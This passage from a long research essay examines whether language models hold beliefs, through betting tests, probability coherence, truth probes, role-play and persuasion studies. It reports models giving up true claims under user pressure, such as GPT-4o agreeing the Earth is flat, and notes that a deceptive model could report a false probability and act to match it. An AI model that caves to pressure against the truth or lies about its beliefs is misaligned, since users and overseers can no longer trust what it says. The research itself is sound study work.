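| 9 points | 9 false alarms | 10% | Yes |
| 19 points | 19 false alarms | 5% | Yes |

A model that declined the bet at 2 points and accepted it at 4 would look inconsistent to a tester who counted matching answers, but its degree of belief could be 25% both times.

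### Turning a belief into an answer

Smolin and Wilder don't assume that models follow these rules exactly. For each yes-or-no decision j, they fit the equation

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z).

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model accepts the bet or takes the action, and Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) is the probability that it does so when its belief is z. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half, positive above that and negative below it. The constant αⱼ sets how readily the model acts, and βⱼ sets how sharply its choices respond to its belief. The model's threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not, which is where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ.

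For example, suppose a model's threshold is 1/3. If βⱼ is 3, the model acts 11% of the time when z is 0.2 and 89% of the time when z is 0.5. If βⱼ is 1, it acts 33% and 67% of the time, so its choices depend less on its belief.

When the prompt asks for a numerical probability, they assume that the answer follows the distribution

Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

The average of this distribution is z, which puts the latent number on the same scale as ordinary probabilities. φ measures precision. If z is 0.3 and φ is 20, the reported probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a larger φ would bring them closer to 0.3. A similar logit equation covers the two prompts with five options.

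They require βⱼ to be positive, so that a model becomes more likely to act as z rises. This follows from what a belief is supposed to do. Suppose acting gains G if the event happens and loses L if it doesn't. The expected advantage of acting is zG − (1 − z)L, which grows with z. An agent may choose somewhat randomly, but if it favours an option more as the option gets better, it must act more often at higher z.

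Without this requirement, a single latent number could account for any set of decisions. One could write a model's 13 decisions as the digits of a number, such as 0.1011001110100, and recover every decision from it, but that number wouldn't be a degree of belief in anything.

They also assume that once z is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of one another. If something else made a model's answers vary together, such as a general reluctance to bet on certain kinds of patient, the predictions would be less accurate.

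### How much does one number predict?

The researchers fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by concordance, a version of AUROC that also works for answers with more than two possible values.

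For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Concordance was much lower for weak models. The predictions barely improved with two latent numbers instead of one, or with a more flexible relation between z and the answers.

Separate values of αⱼ and βⱼ for every prompt give the equations some of the freedom that a separate decoder for each language had. A model could demand far better odds for bets than for equivalent decisions, and the fitted αⱼ would absorb the difference. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter test with one α and one β for all the framings:

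logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)],

where τⱼ is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 1/3. They fitted this equation on two of the framings (bets, costs and stated thresholds) and predicted the decisions in the remaining one. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1. Weaker models lost much more accuracy than they had in the original test.

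In weak models, the fitted thresholds differed between framings that should have been equivalent. Models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the matching decision. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, which also makes some people refuse favourable bets. The differences were largely absent in the strongest model, whose thresholds were also closest to those in the instructions.

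In the best models, a tester hardly needs all 16 prompts, because the numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. Performance here means concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, a concordance of 0.86 from one answer and 0.90 from all of them would give 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

A model can report its credence well but explain poorly how it reached that credence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that models act as if they prioritize certain attributes but have only limited ability to identify which attributes drive their decisions. Similarly, a doctor might estimate a patient's risk well but be wrong about which symptom mattered most in that estimate.

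### Half the variation comes from the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's estimate depends on the reasoning it writes first. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases from each domain, five separate times per case, without having to settle on a number. They then made five copies of each piece of reasoning and had the model give a probability after each copy. This produced 25 answers per case for each model, or 750 per domain.

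About half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) among the answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model started with. The rest arose after the copies separated. For example, if the 25 answers for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the initial reasoning alone would account for a standard deviation of about 7 points.

A further experiment sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each one with all 16 prompts. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning. But answers that followed different pieces still predicted each other to some extent, so separate runs of a model tended to have similar beliefs about a case.

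A tester who puts each framing in a new conversation may therefore be sampling different beliefs. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 30% in one conversation and 36% in another, it should decline the first bet in the table in the first conversation and accept it in the second. The answers conflict, but each follows from the belief the model had reached in that conversation. To isolate the effect of framing, testers can copy the same reasoning into each conversation before they vary the question.

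### Bets against a model's own forecast

Other experiments make models look much less coherent. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and then offered them bets at odds set by the site's forecasts. A model should bet on an event if it considers the event likelier than the site's forecast, and against it if less likely. No model's bets matched its stated confidence more than 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their stated confidence in more than half of cases.

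Both GPT models and both Gemini models could do the arithmetic, since they always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin. Their bets on real events were also stable, with a correlation of about 90% between two versions of the task that called for different attitudes to risk. So the bets were driven by something systematic other than the confidence that the researchers had measured.

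The betting prompt included the market price and the confidence prompt didn't. This might explain why a model's bets don't match its stated confidence, but it doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side. The price is evidence, since it reflects what other forecasters think, so a model could reasonably move its estimate towards it. A model that put the chance at 60% and moved halfway towards a price of 45% would reach 52.5%. That is still above the price, so the model should still bet on the event, only with less money.

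How the team measured confidence may explain more of the mismatch. In one method, the model answered "T" or "F", and the team calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely may almost always choose "T", so this method could put its confidence at 0.95. If the market price is 0.80, the model should bet against the event based on its 60% estimate, but the method would count that bet as a contradiction. However, the team also found mismatches when models stated their confidence as a number. Pal and colleagues accept that their methods may not capture the belief a model acts on, and that the model may have no such fixed belief.

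Pal and colleagues' standard differs from Smolin and Wilder's. Suppose a model's credence always equals the probability it states, but it accepts a 2-to-1 bet only when that probability is above one half. At 40%, it turns down a bet it should accept. Pal and colleagues would count this as a failure to act on its belief. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis would fit a threshold of one half and correctly predict the refusal. A believer can have bad rules for betting, so the refusal shows that the model isn't following the instructions well, not that it lacks a belief.

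The two sets of results disagree more directly about capable models. Pal and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models, whereas Smolin and Wilder found that coherence broadly rose with capability. But consistency also tended to rise with task performance in Pal and colleagues' experiments, with an average correlation of 0.51, though seven models are too few to estimate the correlation well. Smolin and Wilder also tested newer models, including two from the GPT-5.6 family.

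Pal and colleagues also let models look up answers to trivia questions with a search tool. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relation was far from perfect and was close to zero for some combinations of model and method. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar problem when wrong answers are penalized. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering when the penalties were high enough that they should often have declined. In terms of the logit equation, their threshold for answering changed too little as the penalty changed. By contrast, the strongest model's thresholds for bets and screening were nearly correct, which suggests that success at explicit decision problems may not carry over to how a model ordinarily decides whether to answer.

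### What a reported probability leaves out

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't require knowing a model's preferences. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, using four medical tasks and four model set-ups: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

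If a reported probability p contains everything a model knows about whether a patient is ill, its decision a should add no information about the truth θ:

a ⊥ θ | p,

where the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". For example, take all the patients to whom a model gave a 30% chance of heart disease. If the ones it diagnosed with heart disease had it more often than the others, its decisions drew on something that the reported 30% left out.

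All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how much information the reported probability left out, Yamin and colleagues used it to predict each patient's true condition, with and without the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5 to 6% for the other set-ups. Some individual reductions were larger, such as 22% for DeepSeek R1 on heart disease.

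A model can fail this test even if one belief determines everything it does. Suppose its credence that a patient has a disease is 0.2 for half of a group and 0.4 for the other half, but it reports 0.3 for everyone. It diagnoses the disease whenever its credence is above one third. If its credences are accurate, 40% of the patients it diagnoses have the disease, compared with 20% of the rest. The diagnosis adds information to the report because the report is imprecise, not because the model has a second belief.

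Smolin and Wilder's approach allows for such imprecision by inferring z from many answers. In a related test that used this z instead of the reported probability, the remaining dependence was below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. This test is somewhat easier to pass, because they inferred z partly from the decision they were testing.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether higher reported probabilities went with a shift towards the actions that make more sense when the patient is ill. This pattern was clear in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated in only one. The researchers also tested framing directly by telling models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated, while Llama 4 Scout's changed substantially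 more.

Passing all these tests would show that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the reported belief. Yamin and colleagues call this "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it. A skilled deceiver could pass them by reporting a false probability and choosing its actions to match.

### Probabilities that don't add up

A set of beliefs can also break the rules of probability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) look for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. For example, someone who gives two rival outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1.

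Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They suggest that separate conversations lack "a persistent common representation".

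Dutch books can be compatible with the finding that one number explains a model's answers, because small random errors are enough to create a Dutch book but hardly affect a ranking of cases. Suppose a model's credences vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each report adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The credences then account for 94% of the variation in the reports. Two reports about the same patient will still usually differ a little, and a bettor could profit from every difference, so the number of Dutch books doesn't show how large the errors are.

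The improvement within one conversation is also weak evidence of a shared belief. When a model's previous answer of 0.6 is in its context, it can give the rival outcome 0.4 simply by subtracting from 1.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, examine how models change their probabilities when they receive evidence. They measure the distance between a model's updated belief and the one that Bayes' theorem gives, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the calculation starts from the model's own estimates of how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence and how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. For example, a model might give a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and consider the evidence four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives 0.8, so an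 answer of 0.65 would be inconsistent with the model's own estimates.

Some ways of presenting evidence to the models produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others produced what looked like a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the tasks. This can happen if a model misjudges how strong the evidence is. If the evidence is really only twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the correct answer is 0.67, and the model's 0.65 is closer than 0.8.

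A model that underreacts to evidence can still have one belief at a time. It could reach 0.65 when it should reach 0.8, then use 0.65 consistently in every forecast, bet and decision. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their decision tests didn't necessarily have more coherent probabilities. Coherence with probability theory may still improve with capability, as *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports for models that had only their initial training on text.

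### Would any competent reader give the same answers?

The 16 prompts for a kidney patient all contain the same profile. Any competent reader would give a higher probability of illness to an 80-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure than to a healthy 25-year-old, and would also recommend screening more often and accept more bets that the older patient is ill. The latent number might therefore describe how risky the patient looks rather than a state of the model.

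One check is to predict one model's decisions from another model's reported probabilities. If GPT-5.6 Terra's reports predicted DeepSeek's decisions as well as DeepSeek's own reports did, we would learn little about DeepSeek in particular from z. Smolin and Wilder didn't make this comparison. Their branching experiment came closest, because it kept the case the same while the reasoning changed. Answers that followed the same reasoning predicted one another better, so the case alone can't explain all of the agreement. But another competent model might give much the same answers if it received the same patient profile followed by DeepSeek's reasoning.

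For an interpretationist, who attributes the beliefs that make best sense of behaviour, a model's agreement with other competent readers need not count against its having beliefs. If two doctors read the same chart and both conclude that the patient has a 30% risk, each believes it, and we would expect competent people with the same evidence to agree. In an essay on whether models have beliefs, Wilder argues that behaviour can be perfectly predictable without any belief. Predictions therefore support attributing beliefs only if they come from treating the system as a reasonably rational agent that believes what it should, given its information. On this view, such agreement is part of the case for belief.

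The objection matters more when we want to know what a particular model believes. To test whether a model is lying, we need to know its own belief, and an estimate of what any sensible reader would think is a poor substitute if the model has made an unusual mistake. Cases where models disagree are therefore the most informative. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% risk when other models average 15%. If it also screens that patient and accepts bets that the others decline, its own credence explains something that the patient's profile alone doesn't. Researchers could test this across many cases by checking whether a model's own reports help predict its decisions even after accounting for the average report from other models.

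Even then, z might be an estimate that the model makes afresh for each prompt. All 16 prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a strong model could write down a risk of about 25% each time and compare it with the threshold the question implied. Many human judgments are also formed on demand, as when a doctor is asked about a new patient's kidneys and has no opinion until she reads the chart. But the belief that vipers are vertebrates has to be recalled, because the question doesn't supply the answer. Researchers could extend the test to such beliefs by offering a model bets on facts it has to recall, and checking whether one credence per fact predicts its choices as well as one credence per patient does.

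## What happens when the conversation or the role changes?

A model processes a question together with the conversation before it, so its answer can change even when the question's wording stays the same. Whether the answer should change depends on what the earlier text does.

| Text before the question | Question | What a believer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant: a recipe for lentil soup | Is a viper a vertebrate? | Keep the belief and the answer |
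| Evidence: an email in which Ana says she has moved to Porto | Where does Ana live? | Change the belief and the answer |
| Pressure: "If you were my friend, you'd agree that vipers have no backbone" | Is a viper a vertebrate? | Keep the belief and the answer |
| A new speaker: "Answer as Aristotle" | Does the Sun go round the Earth? | Answer "yes" but still believe that it doesn't |

Only the soup recipe is plainly a meaning-preserving change. If r is irrelevant text and c is the rest of the context, the invariance criterion requires

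b(x, c + r) = b(x, c).

Ana's email is a reason to change one's mind, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Asking the model to answer as Aristotle changes the question to what Aristotle would have said.

Pressure is harder to classify, because an objection can also be evidence. Suppose a user asks "Are you sure?" after 20% of a model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the model's credence in an answer is 0.9, the odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1. The objection is three times as likely if the answer is wrong, so the odds should fall to 3 to 1 and the credence to 0.75. The model should become less sure but give the same answer. If the user objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the model's credence should stay the same.

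*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* sets a more modest standard. Some models may defer to users more readily than others, but a model shouldn't defer more often when it is confident than when it is unsure.

### A hundred made-up statements

Dies and colleagues tested 16 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Their test, P-StaT, also uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

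For the internal test, they trained one probe to separate true statements from all the others, then trained a second with the invented statements labelled as true. They counted a retraction whenever the first probe classified a true statement as true and the second didn't. For the test of answers, they asked each model whether a true statement was true, false or neither, first on its own and then after a list of 100 invented statements.

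The highest retraction rates were 32.7% for word definitions in the internal test and 36.3% for cities in the answers. These are shares of all the true statements tested; as shares of the statements first judged true, they are about 47% and 59%.

Neither change rewords the statement. In the internal test, only the labels used to train the probe change, while the model reads the same statement and produces the same activations both times. A retraction shows that the probe's boundary has moved, but not that the model has stopped believing anything. The boundary can easily move if invented definitions produce activations similar to those for real ones. For cities, the internal rate was only 2.1%, hardly more than the 1.8% when the team labelled random noise as true.

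The answers do come from the model, but the 100 statements about places that don't exist are relevant to the question, because they may suggest that it is about an imaginary world. "Neither true nor false" would then be a reasonable reply, but the test counts it as a retraction. Dies and colleagues didn't try a list of 100 ordinary statements, so some of the effect may come from having any long list before the question. Invented names can't be the whole explanation, because statements from familiar fiction led to retractions for 26.1% of the city statements. The answers were also unreliable with nothing before the question. The models accepted only 61% of the true statements about cities, whereas the probes accepted 94%.

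### Giving way under argument

Some models change their stated beliefs almost as soon as they are pressed. In *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried several persuasive strategies on six models. For the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes in its stated beliefs came after the first persuasive message. Models changed their stated beliefs sooner when they were asked how confident they were.

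In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims that people rarely give up: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, and that a believer should therefore protect even without a good reply to an argument against it.

They began each conversation by asserting the opposite of one of these claims, and the model rejected that assertion. They then challenged the model up to 20 times, in four ways, without offering evidence about the claim itself. They appealed to friendship or trust, argued that the model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing.

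All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to trust their judgment over its own. In February 2026, the team tested eight newer models, some of which rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked before. In a supplement to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had resisted on all five claims. In the later version, they report that every model eventually gave way to more philosophical arguments followed by criticism of how it was arguing. The newer models typically first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then conceded that the same was true of their confidence in facts about the world, and finally withdrew the claim.

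These results show that the models can give way, but not how often they do. Suspending judgment counted as giving way, and one run in five was enough. A model that withdrew a claim once in 100 replies would get the same mark as one that withdrew it every time. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people. A philosophy student who can't answer a sceptic might say in a seminar that nobody knows whether the Earth is round, but still plan a flight on the assumption that it is.

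A better test would ask a model that has just accepted a flat Earth for the shortest route from London to Tokyo, and check whether it still uses a round Earth to work it out. GPT-4o did then explain day and night by a sun that circles overhead, but it might have written the same thing if it had only been playing along. Sokol and colleagues accept that their evidence can't rule this out, and conclude only that the five claims didn't behave like core beliefs under these conditions. People give up ordinary beliefs too, so a model that abandons a claim may have believed it before.

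### A truth direction that flips

A model that is only playing along with a false claim might still represent the claim as false in its activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

They used yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The right answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" as its reply and once with "No", and trained a linear probe on the activations at that word to tell right replies from wrong ones.

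To summarise the results, they calculated a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = the sum over questions q of φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer).

Suppose the probe scores the right answer to a question at 3 and the wrong answer at −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores become −1 and 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3. A negative total means that the probe scores wrong answers higher than right ones on average.

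A very short conversation made the margin negative, meaning the probe now tended to score false answers as factual. The user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of the real answers, and two example questions then received false replies. The probe may have been detecting which reply fit the conversation, which is normally the true one.

The team therefore trained a new probe on questions asked with and without the opposite-day conversation, labelling the answers as factually true or false in both cases. The probe needed a direction that separated true from false answers even when the conversation called for false ones.

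They then tested the new probe after two longer conversations. One was a published discussion with a model about whether it was conscious. In the other, a model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the team gave it the text as if it had. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were right.

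| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

In both long conversations, the new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The results were similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

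Gemma therefore nearly passed the invariance test where the earlier text was irrelevant. Other results make it less likely that its failures on the topic of the conversation were due to persuasion. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one said that they were conscious and the other denied it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, which is not how people usually change their minds. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its own earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

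Openly fictional stories changed the margin much less. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed it, and one about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues think the activations adapt to the role the model is playing, and that the model's underlying knowledge or beliefs may not have changed.

Some of the questions may also have changed meaning. In "Do you experience qualia?", a question about conscious experience, "you" plausibly refers to Gemma at the start, but after a long conversation it may refer to the character in the script. The chakras conversation is better evidence because the right answers to its questions should be less ambiguous.

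The probe reads the activation after the answer has appeared, so it can't show that the truth direction affects which answer Gemma gives. In a separate experiment, the team edited activations just before the answer. One edit made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely to do so after the chakras conversation. A tester therefore can't assume that a direction found outside a conversation has the same meaning within it.

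### Playing Darwin

Roles don't always affect a truth signal so strongly. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They then applied a truth probe to false claims that these people would probably have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light.

When prompted to play a figure, the model always identified itself as that person, but the truth signal for its claims to be that person barely changed. Even after extra training on 300 replies in character, the signal moved by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained model stood by these identity claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would have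 accepted. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, as an actor playing Darwin might improvise a line expressing doubt.

Training on bad medical advice had a larger effect. A model trained this way can start to behave harmfully in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one such Llama model, false claims that denied or defended historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards the true end of the scale. When challenged, the model stood by 56% of the false claims in a wider set.

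The content of the earlier text may explain why the truth signal flipped in Gemma but not in Llama. Gemma's context included a long discussion of chakras, whereas the Darwin prompt described a character but gave no argument that the aether exists. Where the researchers measured the signal seems a less likely explanation. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations during the model's own reply, and Sturgeon and colleagues read them while the statement was in the user's message, where the character might not be active. But when Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the model's reply instead, the results hardly changed. Researchers could test whether the earlier text matters by having "Darwin" defend the aether over several turns before they apply the probe.

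### Whose belief is it?

When Gemma's truth signal flips each time the speaker changes in an argument, we could say that Gemma is inconsistent, or that two characters each have one consistent belief. The right description depends on whether the belief belongs to the model's weights, one running conversation, or a character the model plays.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make language models seem more human than they are. In 2023, he and two colleagues proposed describing what chatbots do as role-play. On this view, a stable answer within one role shows only that the model plays the part consistently. An actor who says in every performance that a ghost haunts the castle isn't reporting a belief. To show that the model itself holds a belief, researchers would need to find, among other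 things, an internal state that persists when the role changes. T, the set of changes that should leave the belief unchanged, would then include "Answer as Aristotle", at least in tests of activations.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a different answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for states we can attribute to a system based on its behaviour, without deciding whether they are real beliefs. He attributes them to a thread, which is a conversation together with its memory. The model's weights are a poor candidate, because the same model can behave very differently in different conversations. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass between several computers and one computer may run many conversations at once. A thread can continue even when a different model takes over.

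If Chalmers is right, two conversations can have different beliefs without inconsistency. Many rewording tests put each version of a question in a new conversation, so on his view they compare different believers. To test a single conversation, researchers could copy it up to some point and ask a different version of the question in each copy, much as Smolin and Wilder did with a model's reasoning.

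Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, agree that a conversation is a good candidate, but only while the same model runs it. They call a conversation run by one model a virtual instance. As a model reads and writes, it stores information about each token and uses it to process later ones. Another model can't use this stored information, so it has to process the whole text again. Suppose a model is writing a line of verse that it plans to end with "rabbit". A second model that takes over halfway through receives the text without the plan, so it may choose a different ending.

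They also propose two views based on personas, which are stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The clearest example is the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a persona that appears in many conversations with one model is a single mind.

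In a small experiment, researchers took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claims to be conscious. They edited the activations stored for the model's earlier replies but left the text unchanged. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. So the persona depended partly on the stored activations, not only on the text.

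Each view requires a different T. The table shows which changes a belief should survive if they bring no new evidence. On every view, a belief should also survive rewording at the same point in a conversation.

| What has the belief | A new conversation | A different model takes over | A new persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thread | No | Yes | Yes |
| A virtual instance | No | No | Yes |
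| A persona in one conversation | No | No | No |
| A persona across conversations | Yes | No | No |

On the last view, if two users tell the same persona contradictory things about a recent event, a single mind may end up believing both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. A test of whether beliefs stay the same across conversations should therefore use facts that don't depend on what each user has said.

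Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. An assistant that plays Darwin is still the assistant, so even on the persona views it should still believe that there is no aether while playing him. Beckmann and Butlin cite the flips in Gemma as evidence that a model's truth signal depends on its persona. But in the scripted argument the signal switched whenever the speaker changed, so the two speakers look more like roles than stable personas.

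Some beliefs may not belong to any one character. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained ten models on immediate reactions that stem from a single core belief. Their other choices shifted towards that belief, even when the models played other roles. The shift happened only when the training presented the reactions as the model's own replies.

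What counts as a lie also depends on what holds the belief. The MASK benchmark compares a model's statement under pressure with its answers to neutral questions asked separately. If the belief belongs to the weights, or to a persona that appears in both settings, a contradiction may be a lie. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the neutral answers reflect the beliefs of a different conversation. They are still evidence, because the same weights produced them, but the tester would also need to find out what the model believed in the conversation where it made the false statement.

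## Can something other than a belief pass the test?

Suppose we write each of 1,000 propositions in ten wordings and label each of the 10,000 resulting sentences "yes" or "no". There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. If all ten wordings of a proposition must get the same label, only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ remain. This invariance requirement rules out all but one in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ of the labellings, but about 10³⁰¹ are left, and at most one of them records what a particular model believes. If the propositions form 500 pairs, each a claim and its negation, also requiring opposite labels within each pair still leaves 2⁵⁰⁰ labellings.

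The survivors are all the labellings that depend only on what a sentence says. Write π(x) for the proposition that a text x expresses, and let g be any function that gives each proposition a number. If b(x) = g(π(x)), then

b(t(x)) = g(π(t(x))) = g(π(x)) = b(x),

because a meaning-preserving change t leaves the proposition alone. Nothing here requires g to have anything to do with belief.

| What a score might track | Same under rewording? | Flips under negation? | Matches the truth on settled questions? |
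|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is about an animal | Yes | No | No |
| The claim is easy to verify | Yes | No | No |
| Most people accept the claim | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| A certain astrologer would say it | Yes | Usually | Except on some subjects |
| The claim is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Easy to verify" fails the negation test because "a viper is a vertebrate" is as easy to check as its negation. Popular opinion and the astrologer's opinions are harder to exclude.

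### Averaging over every wording

There is a simple way to make any model invariant. Let x₁ to xₙ be all the wordings of a proposition, and replace the model's credence in each of them with the average:

b̄(x) = [b(x₁) + … + b(xₙ)] / n.

The average of any function over a list of wordings is invariant if we get the same list whichever wording we start from. For example, the average number of letters across ten wordings is invariant, even though the number of letters in a sentence has nothing to do with belief.

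Suppose a model gives "vipers are vertebrates" a credence of 0.9 in three wordings and 0.1 in a true-or-false format. The average is 0.7. If the wording only adds random error to one underlying credence, 0.7 is a better estimate of that credence than most single answers. But if the model reliably acts on 0.9 in the three wordings and on 0.1 in the true-or-false format, the average doesn't describe anything that guides its behaviour, as with Elga and Rayo's witness.

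The average also depends on which wordings the tester includes. If we add four more true-or-false versions, each with a credence of 0.1, the average falls from 0.7 to 0.4, although the model hasn't changed. So an average over wordings summarises a set of answers. To call it a belief, we would need evidence that it predicts what the model does, for example whether it accepts a bet in a wording that wasn't on the list.

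### A search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in a model's activations without telling the probe which statements were true. They reasoned that truth follows rules of consistency that few other features of a model follow, so a search for consistency should find it. They called their method contrast-consistent search.

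1. Turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No".
2. Record the activation for each text. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
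4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. But it is also zero for a probe that always gives 0.5, so the other term rewards confidence. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has a loss of 0 + 0.25, whereas one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04.

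The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. The probe's accuracy also varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. A misleading introduction cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't reduce the probe's accuracy. However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe under both readings and kept the better result.

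### Two theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this kind of consistency isn't special to knowledge. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0,

which is the lowest possible. If we tossed a coin once for each question and wrote down the results, a probe that reproduced them would be as good, by this measure, as one that tracked the truth.

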